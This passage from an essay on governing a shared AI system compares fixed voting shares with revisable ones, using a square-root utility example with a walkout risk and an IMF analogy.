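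Some parties may also have accepted their shares because they were permanent. A small member might have given up other demands in return for a guaranteed weight, and regular reviews would let the larger members take it back. But the parties can track drift without revising the shares, and the agreement can exclude some guarantees from review.

The value of fixed shares depends partly on whether the bargain would last. Suppose two equal parties value a share at its square root, so each extra point is worth less than the one before, and both expect their relative strength to shift to 70–30 without knowing in whose favour. Fixed shares of 50 are worth 7.07 to each party, while shares that follow strength are worth 6.92 on average, so both prefer fixed shares if they are certain to last. But if the stronger party might walk out, leaving each with the equivalent of 20 points, fixed shares become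 the worse choice once the chance of a walkout exceeds about 6 percent.

Nobody has data on how often parties would abandon a shared AI system. An under-represented party may also do something less drastic than leaving, as China did when it stayed in the IMF but led the founding of a development bank.
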